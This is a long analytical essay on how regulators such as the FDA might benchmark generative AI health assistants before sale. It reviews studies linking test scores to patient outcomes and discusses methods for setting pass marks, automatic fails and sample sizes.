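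Provider groups again urged the FDA this autumn to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The proposal is self-interested, since it would shift liability away from providers, but it is also sensible because only the maker sees all of its product's conversations and can correct a fault for everyone. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors ought to keep their products working well but that "that's not always happening".

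The trade seems reasonable for a product that can do only modest harm, or for one that a few hospitals use under supervision and whose results appear in patients' records. Utah's prescription pilots, whatever their faults, start with a doctor checking each renewal. An unsupervised chest pain assistant released to millions of people at once has neither protection, so the case for requiring evidence before sale is strongest for such a product.

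### What the comments ask for on benchmarking

Most of the groups that have written to the FDA say they want oversight in proportion to risk, but the agency can learn little from that about what to put in a test. Their positions on benchmarking are more informative, though some groups stated theirs before the August paper and may have changed their minds since.

| Group | Date | Position on benchmarking |
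|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | October 2026 | Tests of specific tasks within the product's intended use, developed with industry and standards bodies |
| American College of Radiology | Reported January 2025 | Benchmarks for specific clinical tasks, as part of a standard FDA framework with minimum requirements |
| AdvaMed | Reported January 2025 | Rely on existing review, with no outside laboratories duplicating the FDA's work |
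| AHA | December 2025 | Standards for evaluating products after deployment, with the focus on higher-risk ones |

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it could suggest that a system has general, human-like ability. It would rather establish where a product performs reliably, where it does not, and what its maker has done about the weak points. The tasks it would test include gathering information from a patient and recognising when to escalate. Both are also in the FDA's list of elements, so the disagreement over content is smaller than the wording suggests. The Chamber drew on feedback from foundation model providers as well as device makers, so its letter reflects the views of at least some AI developers.

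It also warns that sharp category boundaries would lead makers to design around the boundary rather than the risk. A pass mark could have a similar effect, since a company whose assistant scored 89% would have a strong incentive to work on the two or three questions that would take it to 90%, whether or not those questions mattered most to patients.

The radiologists come closest to supporting an exam. They told the FDA that review before sale needed significant changes, and asked for standardised testing protocols and mandatory testing across diverse patient populations. But they also want each hospital to validate a product locally, because a product that works well in one place may do worse in another. AdvaMed doubts that outside laboratories understand products well enough to judge them. If it is right, that rules out one obvious way of running a common exam.

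Other groups have been less specific in public. The AMA describes its position as risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which is compatible with almost any kind of test. The hospitals filed again on 19 October, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, asked the same day for risk-based oversight and clear accountability, Targeted News Service reported. In an earlier letter, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked for guidance specific to generative AI but no "burdensome regulatory mandates", which would presumably include a compulsory pass mark. It preferred that companies, hospitals and the FDA work out the details together.

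Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, has a different priority. He told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers market them for health. An exam or a better device review that covered only products their makers call medical would not help the people he has in mind.

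## Do test scores predict how an assistant performs with patients?

Testing assistants before sale makes patients safer only if the assistants that pass do less harm than the ones that fail would have done. Nobody has measured this difference. No regulator enforces a pass mark, so there are no failed products to compare with, and no study seems to have compared test scores with performance in ordinary use for a large number of assistants. Researchers have instead studied people using chatbots on invented cases, chatbots advising how urgently to seek care, and clinicians working with an assistant.

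A score can show what an assistant knows and whether it gives the same answer twice, but not what people will ask, leave out, misread or ignore. A test case about chest pain includes when the pain started, where it spread and the fact that the patient was sweating. A real patient might type "tight chest, is it stress?", forget to mention the sweating, and go to bed after reading only the first line of the reply.

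Doctors fill in missing information by asking patients questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. An exam that supplies the whole history in each case doesn't test whether an assistant can ask the right questions. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that no benchmark, however good, can establish by itself that its scores track real outcomes.

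### People using a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine facing a medical problem at home. Three doctors had developed ten scenarios from NICE's summaries for clinicians and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use anything they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or a site such as the NHS's. The study ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now several generations old.

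| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one when talking to participants | Chose the right level of care when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

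Information was lost in both directions between participants and the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants began 16 of them with an incomplete description, though they added more symptoms later in seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be right. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

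Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how participants did. On some topics a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

This is strong evidence against relying on MedQA, but weaker evidence about an exam built from guidelines. The study mostly compared scores across medical topics, and some topics had so few questions (tinnitus had six) that the scores were noisy. It also included only three models, too few to properly test whether products with higher scores serve their users better. Command R+ had the lowest score on identifying conditions when tested alone and the highest in conversation, but the margins of error in conversation overlap.

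The models also chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, even when given the full scenario. They would have failed any sensible exam on when to seek care, so the study doesn't show what happens when people use an assistant that has passed one.

Adding simulated patients to the exam may not show how an assistant performs with real people. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their results on each scenario only weakly predicted the real participants' results for the level of care, and didn't predict them at all for the conditions. Newer models may imitate patients better, but a regulator would need to check them against people first.

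Some users benefit much more from these tools than others. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked through cases, and those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which details matter and can recognise a plausible answer. An exam result may therefore be more informative for an assistant aimed at clinicians than for one aimed at the public.

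### Triage and the format of the answer

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health soon after OpenAI first released it in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, based the correct answers on clinical guidelines and their own judgement, and ran each case in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. It under-triaged, or chose too low a level of urgency, in 51.6% of its responses to emergency cases.

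That figure comes from 64 responses to four cases, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and other textbook emergencies, the product never under-triaged. So it may handle most emergencies well but fail on conditions where the danger lies in how fast the patient is getting worse, and it would have passed an exam made of textbook cases.

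Changing details that a guideline might not mention also affected the responses. In borderline cases, the advice changed 13.3% of the time when family or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. When a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions of the case, but in none when normal blood tests were added.

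Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, replied that much of the 51.6% came from the way the test asked its questions. It required a single letter, banned clarifying questions and told the product to use only the information in the message. They gave the same 60 cases to six newer models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and varied the format. These are the results for the four emergency cases:

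| Format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient-style wording, answer by letter | 21% |
| Patient-style wording, answer in free text | 50% |

In every free-text response counted as a miss, the model advised that the patient be seen the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so the graders recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". The format had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25.

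A score that changes this much with the format can't reliably predict how an assistant performs with patients. A better test would probably use the assistant the way people do, including follow-up questions, and check that small changes to the test don't reverse the result. Examiners would also have to decide whether "see a doctor today" is a dangerous answer to an asthma attack, and doctors may disagree. A physician who reviewed 15 disputed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues chose a level of care within the original test's accepted range in only six cases.

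Free-text answers create a further problem because graders read them more patiently than patients do. *CARE-Bench* (2026) describes a user who types only that they feel dizzy. The assistant replies with self-care tips and emergency warnings, and asks its questions at the end. This reply might earn full marks on a rubric because it contains everything the rubric lists, but a dizzy person may not find the one thing to do next.

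Tests like these can still show differences between products. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, three chatbots answered questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Differences of that size probably affect patients, but nobody has compared how often users of the three products come to harm.

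In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time. They also gave high ratings to nearly all their other answers, so the ratings could not be used to decide which cases to hand to a human.

There is less evidence from real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, reports under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2% and no serious adverse events that the studies attributed to the tools. The studies were small, and at least one dates from the COVID-19 surge, so they provide little evidence about today's chatbots. In that study, 53% of the people whom the tool classed as emergencies did not go to an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have got better or found help elsewhere, but others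 presumably ignored the advice, which an exam would still have marked as correct.

### Clinicians with an assistant

In the study based on BMJ Best Practice, Bergamaschi and colleagues also tested whether AI helps doctors follow guidelines. Nine primary care physicians with American-style board certification wrote management plans for 200 of the software-written cases, one physician per case. They could use ordinary references but not AI. Each physician could then revise their plan after seeing one from Gemini 3 Flash, which had searched the web and combined four drafts.

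AI assistance raised the share of plans that fully followed the guidance from 50.5% to 70.0%. It moved 51 plans up at least one grade and 6 down. Plans with a major error fell from four to two, too few to draw a conclusion from. The gain was largest on specialist cases, where adherence doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%.

The 50.5% score is not a fair measure of these doctors. More than half the cases concerned hospital or specialist care. Busy doctors also write short notes about what to do next, and the scoring penalised anything they left out. A Gemini model graded the plans. The study had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

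Even a perfectly fair adherence score would not show that patients did better. A plan that adds a missing blood test scores higher whether or not the result would have changed anything. Whether a prescription helps also depends on whether the patient takes the tablets and responds to them. Bergamaschi and colleagues also cite a study in ordinary clinics in which doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which presents another guideline-based test, likewise does not equate its scores with clinical effectiveness or readiness for use.

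Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, provides the best evidence on how following guidelines relates to patient outcomes. Around 2020 it built simple reminders into its electronic records, and within a year adherence to national guidelines rose from about 40% to over 90%. Penda still found large gaps in how its clinicians took histories, made diagnoses and managed patients, because the reminders covered only some common conditions.

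Penda's next tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o and checked the clinician's notes during the visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician had to read a red one before going on. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, which means the tool avoided roughly one treatment error for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

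*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of nearly the same tool, again with GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients treated by 103 clinical officers, who deliver most primary care in Kenya. The odds that a clinician recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool, compared with 2.0% of the others. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all.

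The trial also shows that clinicians can fail to act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, which would have earned a good score on an exam. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those visits and ignored it in 23.2%, and the experts thought the clinician's response was justified in just 28.4%. Clinicians who feel free to ignore an assistant can also ignore the 4% of alerts that were unsafe.

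In the Chinese hospital trial, where patients consulted a chatbot before their appointment, the effect also depended on the doctor. Chen and colleagues found that prescriptions fell and tests rose mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, while doctors who stressed their own authority hardly changed. Every patient used the same chatbot, so its exam score would not have predicted this difference.

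These results suggest that a low score is more informative than a high one. An assistant that can't identify when chest pain is an emergency will seldom get a user to hospital, however well it communicates. Even one that can may fail, because the user has to describe the pain, understand the reply and act on it.

### When every product passes

*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenEvidence's Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA. The usual pass mark for humans is about 60%. Part of such a score may reflect contamination, meaning the model saw the questions in training. Contamination aside, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly consider such tests insufficient for judging whether a model is ready for the clinic,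 because they measure recall more than practical usefulness.

When every assistant gets nearly everything right, a hospital can't use the scores to tell which one is safer. A few hundred questions can easily miss rare errors, as with Utah's thresholds for prescription renewals, so two assistants with perfect scores may differ greatly in how often they make mistakes.

Such a test can still set a minimum standard. Nearly every driver passes the eyesight check, but it is worth having because it keeps a few people off the road. An exam on emergency warning signs could similarly screen out a product built on an old or very cheap model, or one whose library contains outdated guidelines. Some weak models are still available, and the lowest scorer on AusClinBench got barely half the questions right without the relevant rule. But a minimum standard only works if it covers the failures that matter,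 and a perfect MedQA score doesn't rule out the asthma error in ChatGPT Health.

Examiners can also write harder questions. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built *LiveClin* from recent case reports, with 6,605 questions on 1,407 patients, and plan to renew it twice a year. When they published it in February, the best of 26 models got only 35.7% of the cases right. A test this hard spreads the models' scores out again, but the differences may not match the risk to patients, because published case reports tend to describe unusual illnesses and most harm from a consumer chatbot would probably involve common ones.

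### What doctors' exam scores predict

The same question applies to medical licensing exams, and researchers have had decades to study it. In 2014, John Norcini and colleagues reported that among foreign-trained doctors treating hospital patients in Pennsylvania, those with higher scores on Step 2 of the US exam had lower patient death rates years after the test. A score 20 points higher, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with a 4% lower risk of death.

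In a larger study, published in JAMA in 2024, Bradley Gray and colleagues compared newly trained hospital doctors who scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine board exam with those in the bottom quarter. Patients of the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within a week of admission. If 3.5% of patients die in that week, this is about three fewer deaths per thousand patients. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training did not predict deaths, so it isn't obvious that supervised practice is more informative than an exam.

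The effects are real but modest, as expected, because many things besides the doctor affect survival. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, differences between physicians accounted for 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death and differences between hospitals for 12%. Exams also predict misconduct and poor practice to some extent. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links low marks in British postgraduate exams to later disciplinary action. Other evidence is weaker than it sounds, because several studies described in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* only relate one exam to another.

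These findings don't prove that the knowledge tested in the exam saves lives. Doctors with high scores may also be more diligent or get jobs in better hospitals, and statistical adjustment removes only part of those differences. The studies also leave out almost everyone who failed, because those people never got a licence. They therefore link scores to patient outcomes only among doctors who passed, and can't be used to judge whether the pass mark is in the right place.

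The link between test scores and performance with patients could easily be weaker for software, since a model can have a doctor's knowledge without the habits that usually come with it. A link would also be harder to detect, because the leading models' scores are bunched near the top of MedQA, whereas doctors' scores vary widely enough to reveal a 4% or 8% difference.

Researchers can't randomly assign doctors a level of knowledge, a limitation that Norcini and colleagues acknowledged, but they could randomly assign patients to two AI assistants with different scores, provided both were safe enough to use, and see which group did better. Because every copy of a version is the same, the result would apply to everyone who used that version, whereas a study of doctors can only estimate what happens on average.

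### The argument for measuring treatment outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid think the field is repeating two mistakes that medicine tried to correct in the 1990s. One was trusting expert opinion over data. The other was judging treatments by surrogate endpoints, which are measurements meant to stand in for how patients fare. For example, doctors gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, assuming that fewer irregular beats meant fewer deaths. A trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo.

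A guideline score is a surrogate for patient outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid add that language models, unlike doctors, are not trained on what happened to patients after treatment. The large medical models they surveyed had learned from publications, guidelines and often patient records, but apparently not from records that pair treatments with results. Only much smaller models, trained on sequences of events in health records, had learned from such pairings. Kaul and Khurshid want outcome data used in both training and testing, and want medical AI eventually to help write guidelines.

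Clinical guidelines already contain evidence about how treatments affect patients. A trial of about 17,000 patients, published in 1988, found that aspirin cut deaths in the five weeks after a suspected heart attack by about a fifth. An exam question about aspirin in a heart attack relies on that result, so nobody needs to repeat the trial for each chatbot. Real-world records can't easily replace such trials, because doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, and a model trained on the raw results might wrongly attribute their deaths to the treatments.

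Trials that measure how assistants affect patients' health also need to be very large. Agweyu and colleagues decided against extending their trial after simulations suggested they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions. They also point out that a tool for all of primary care has no obvious single outcome to measure. For example, a trial that counted only asthma attacks would miss the tool's effects on patients without asthma.

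This reply works well where a guideline rests on good trials and the patient resembles the people in them. It is weak for the 87-year-old with several conditions, and Kaul and Khurshid are right that an assistant could follow every guideline and still make that patient worse. It also leaves open whether anyone acts on the advice, but a study can measure that without counting deaths. If 47% of people told to go to an emergency department go, a trial of about 800 such people would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 57%. Attendance is also a surrogate, since some of those people won't have needed to go, but it is much closer to what happens to patients than a score on a written case.

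## Where should the pass mark be set?

The 90% pass mark in the earlier examples was only an illustration, and nobody seems to have worked out a better figure for AI health assistants. Examiners face the same problem whenever they write a new exam for people, and they have developed methods for basing the pass mark on judgements about particular questions or candidates instead of choosing a round number.

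### How examiners set a mark for people

A common method is named after William Angoff, a testing specialist who described it in 1971. Examiners recruit a panel of judges who know the job. The judges agree on a description of a candidate who is just competent enough to pass. For each item, each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The examiners average the estimates for each item, and the sum of these averages is the pass mark.

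Suppose three judges do this for five chest pain items, with a newly trained telephone nurse in mind. The estimates are invented.

| Item | Correct answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pressure now, with sweating | Ambulance | 95% | 98% | 95% | 96% |
| Pain six hours ago, no ECG available | Emergency referral | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Pain six hours ago, normal ECG | Same-day assessment | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
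| Pain 30 hours ago | Same-day assessment | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| Sore for three weeks, only when pressing a rib | Ordinary appointment | 90% | 85% | 80% | 85% |

The averages add up to 0.96 + 0.65 + 0.55 + 0.70 + 0.85 = 3.71 marks out of 5, or 74%, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. The result depends on who the judges are. Judge A's estimates alone would give a mark of 78% and Judge B's 72%, or 111 and 102 correct answers on a 142-item exam. Panels usually have more than three judges for this reason, and many hold a second round after the judges see how real candidates did.

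The Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee proposed a compromise between judges' standards and candidates' results. Each judge states the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept. The examiners then use the actual scores to find a mark that fits within both ranges. This makes sense for doctors, because a country needs new ones every year and can't fail nearly all the candidates. It makes less sense for software, because a regulator has no particular need for half of all chatbots to pass, even if a mark of 90% would have failed all but two of the 28 models tested on AusClinBench without reference material.

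In the contrasting-groups method, people who know the candidates' work sort them into competent and not competent without seeing their exam scores. The examiners then set the pass mark where it best separates the two groups. This would be the most convincing way to set a mark for assistants, because it ties the mark to performance outside the exam. But it requires a set of products already known to be safe or unsafe with patients, and nobody has one. A regulator couldn't use the method for the first exam, but could after a few years of good monitoring.

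### What is a barely competent model?

Angoff's method is available now, but it requires the judges to picture the candidate, which they can do for a nurse. A nurse who knows what to do when the ECG machine is broken will almost certainly call an ambulance for a man with crushing chest pain, so a nurse who gets four of the five items right has probably missed one of the harder ones.

A model's errors may not follow that order. A model could answer the last four items correctly, miss the first, and pass with 80%. ChatGPT Health did something similar in the triage study described earlier, when it recognised every stroke and meningitis case but rated many severe asthma attacks as less urgent than emergencies. Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, so a judge would have to estimate the difficulty of the wording as well as the clinical problem, and even an experienced clinician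 has no obvious basis for judging how a wording will affect a model.

The judges could instead decide how often a product could get each item wrong and still be fit for sale. For the man with crushing pain, they might accept one error in a thousand. For the person whose pain stopped 30 hours ago, they might accept one in ten, provided the error was to send him to hospital too soon. Clinicians can make these judgements about harm without knowing how a language model works. This method also sets a separate limit for each kind of item, which a single total would not.

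### As good as whom?

Another approach is to test clinicians and require the product to match them. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper suggests two possible comparisons for many devices. One is with the median practising clinician. The other is with a panel of experts, whose shared view would stand for the accepted standard of care. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA also asks whether the clinicians should be generalists or specialists, and whether to test the device alone or together with the clinician who uses it.

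A panel's consensus is a demanding standard because groups tend to outperform their members. If five doctors each get 80% of cases right and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 94% of the time. The gain is smaller with real doctors, because they have similar training and make some of the same mistakes. Even so, a product that agreed with the panel on 90% of cases might still be better than any doctor on it. A panel is most useful for deciding which answers are correct, and how often a product must give those answers is a separate decision.

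The median clinician's score would give a regulator a specific pass mark. If 101 telephone nurses take the exam and the middle one scores 84%, an assistant that also scores 84% is at least as good as half of them on these cases. However, this pass mark may be uncomfortably low. In the Google-led study, doctors working without AI wrote plans that fully followed the guidance only half the time. The test was hard on them, but few regulators would call 50% a safe standard. The median also doesn't correspond to anything in negligence law, which requires reasonable care. Half of all clinicians are below the median at any task, and most of them aren't negligent. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how a comparison with the average clinician would affect liability.

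The pass mark can also be too high. Many people who ask a chatbot about chest pain at night would otherwise use a search engine or do nothing, so an assistant slightly worse than the median nurse could still improve their care. But a flaw in a popular assistant recurs in every similar conversation, while a poor nurse harms a limited number of people and colleagues may notice. That is a good reason to set the pass mark above the median nurse's performance for emergencies, where an error can be fatal, and at the median elsewhere.

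Whether a product is compared with generalists or specialists should depend on whose work it does. An assistant for the public does the work of a telephone nurse or a GP, so it should be compared with them. One that helps cardiologists choose between scans should be compared with cardiologists, because generalists would set an easy standard.

Where a clinician will always check the assistant's output, the FDA might test the two together. The pair should have to do better than the clinician alone, since otherwise the product has added nothing. But a good doctor can make up for a bad assistant. Suppose doctors get 90% of cases right alone and 91% with an assistant that gets only 70% right, because they ignore most of its mistakes. The pair would pass, but patients would be at risk once the doctors got busy and began to trust the assistant. The assistant should therefore also have to meet a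 minimum score on its own.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to treating products for the public as riskier just because the user is a patient. It would look at what checks exist between the software's output and the decision. Software that gathers information for a later appointment passes it to a clinician, while software that recommends changing a dose today does not. On that reasoning, the chest pain assistant would still face a high pass mark, since nobody checks its advice before the user acts on it.

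### Why one average is unsafe

An overall score lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose an exam has 200 items, ten of them emergencies. An assistant that misses every emergency but gets everything else right scores 95%. AusClinBench, an existing test, has the same problem. Twenty of its 142 questions are about triage red flags, so a model could get 14 of those 20 wrong and still score 90% if it made no other mistakes.

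*InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025), a benchmark for chatbots that support family caregivers, tested four models in 17 scripted conversations, some with more than twenty exchanges. The overall score combined five areas. Safety, mainly noticing and responding to a crisis such as suicidal thoughts, counted for 20%, while cultural fit, relationship quality and practical support together counted for 34%.

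| Model | Overall score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 75.9% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 73.0% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.4% | 44.8% |

The benchmark's pass mark is 70%. If only the average score counted, three models would have passed. The model that did best on safety would have failed, largely because it gave medical advice that the test prohibits. Safety makes up 20% of the total, so a model could score zero on safety and still get about 80% overall.

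Madad deals with this by adding automatic fails. To pass, a model needs at least 70% and no automatic fail in any conversation. It fails automatically if it misses an explicit statement such as "I want to die", gives prohibited medical advice, provides harmful information or encourages emotional dependence. A score between 50% and 70% with no automatic fail leads to manual review. Madad concludes that none of the four models was ready to deploy without further safeguards, such as a fixed rule that hands crises to a human service.

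The scores are weak evidence about current products. The models date from 2025, another AI model graded them, and Madad published before the planned human checks took place. Madad also works for GiveCare, a company in this field. But a regulator could still adapt the pass rule, which doesn't depend on those scores.

A regulator that did so would have to choose the automatic fails carefully. Madad based its ban on medical advice on an Illinois law about AI and therapy, and even suggesting that the user ask for a referral to a specialist can break the ban. Such a rule may suit a companion for tired caregivers, but any useful chest pain assistant would fail it. The dispute over the asthma answers in the triage studies is another reason for care. An automatic fail should therefore cover only answers that almost every clinician would call dangerous, such as telling a man with crushing chest pain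 to go to bed.

Grading errors also matter more under such a rule. If the grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 200, a product that answers every item safely has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm over 40 emergency items, and a 51% chance over 142. In Madad, the AI grader judges crisis detection five times and the majority verdict is used, with low-agreement cases sent to a person. When one flag can keep a product off the market, a clinician should probably read every flagged answer.

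Setting a separate minimum for each domain protects against weaknesses that are serious but wouldn't disqualify a product outright. An examiner might require 95% on emergencies, 90% on drug doses and 80% on routine follow-up, so a product that failed on doses could not make up for it with high scores elsewhere. The domains have to match the product, so a chest pain assistant that never mentions doses doesn't need a dosing section.

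### Missed emergencies and needless ones

A minimum for emergencies has an obvious loophole, since an assistant can meet it by sending everyone to hospital. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA's criteria to count the harm from both needless and missed escalation. Examiners can do this by giving each kind of error a cost that reflects its severity:

total cost = (weight × missed emergencies) + needless escalations

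Suppose three assistants each answer 100 cases, 10 of which are emergencies. The table shows their results when a missed emergency counts as much as 10 false alarms, and when it counts as much as 100.

| Assistant | Missed emergencies | Needless escalations | Accuracy | Cost, weight 10 | Cost, weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone to hospital | 0 | 90 | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| Cautious | 1 | 20 | 79% | 30 | 120 |
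| Relaxed | 4 | 2 | 94% | 42 | 402 |

The relaxed assistant ranks first on plain accuracy, although it misses four emergencies in ten. If a missed emergency counts 10 times as much as an unnecessary trip to an emergency department, the cautious assistant ranks first. If it counts more than 70 times as much, the best product is the one that sends everybody to hospital, which doesn't require software. Calculation can't determine the right weight, because it depends on how many unnecessary trips are worth one heart attack caught in time. A regulator would have to choose the weight openly and defend it.

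The results also depend on how common emergencies are. If one user in a hundred has an emergency rather than one in ten, then among 1,000 users the cautious assistant would miss one emergency and send about 220 people to hospital unnecessarily, while the relaxed one would miss four and send 22. An exam with a realistic mix of cases would contain too few emergencies to measure reliably how often an assistant misses them, so examiners have to include extra ones and then correct the results for the difference.

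A simpler approach is to set two limits, one on the share of emergencies that a product misses and one on the share of other cases that it escalates. Neither rate depends on the mix of cases in the test, and a hospital can work out from them how many errors to expect among its own patients. Makers of diagnostic tests already report the complements of these rates, which are sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom the test catches) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears). The weighted cost is still useful for comparing products that have met both limits.

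### How much of a score is luck

Any exam is a sample of the questions its writers could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If the items are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. AusClinBench has 142 questions, so a product that gets 90% of them right has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 142), or 4.9 percentage points. Its true accuracy, the share it would get right if examiners could ask every such question, could plausibly be between about 85% and 95%.

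Some products that should fail will therefore pass. Take one whose true accuracy is 88%, facing a 90% mark on 142 items. It needs 128 correct answers and would on average get 125. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from one set of questions to another, is √(142 × 0.88 × 0.12), or 3.9, so three extra correct answers would be nothing unusual. Adding up the binomial probabilities of every passing score gives the exact figure:

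P(pass) = Σ C(142, k) × 0.88^k × 0.12^(142 − k), for k from 128 to 142 = 0.26

The product passes by chance about one time in four on a single attempt, and retakes would improve its odds. Conversely, a product with a true accuracy of 92% would fail by chance about one time in six.

Longer exams reduce both errors. Rearranging the margin formula gives the number of items needed:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

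For a score near 90%, a test needs 385 items to achieve a margin of error of three percentage points, 865 for two points and 3,458 for one point. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

| Items | Margin at a score of 90% | Chance that an 88% product passes |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 4.9 points | 26% |
| 400 | 2.9 points | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 3% |
| 3,500 | 1.0 point | under 0.1% |

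A human candidate could not sit through 3,500 questions, but software can answer them in hours, so the expense is mostly in writing and checking them. Rewording the same questions adds much less information than writing new cases, because a model that misses a case in one wording will often miss it in another. If each of 142 cases appears in five wordings and the correlation between answers to the same case is 0.8, the 710 answers contain about as much information as 169 independent ones (710 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8)). Different wordings are still needed to test consistency.

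Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the challenge in the clinical studies that would follow the exam, as with other devices. Innolitics reports that the agency concedes these studies may be too small for traditional measures of effectiveness, and suggests choosing sample sizes the way makers already do for studies of sensitivity and specificity.

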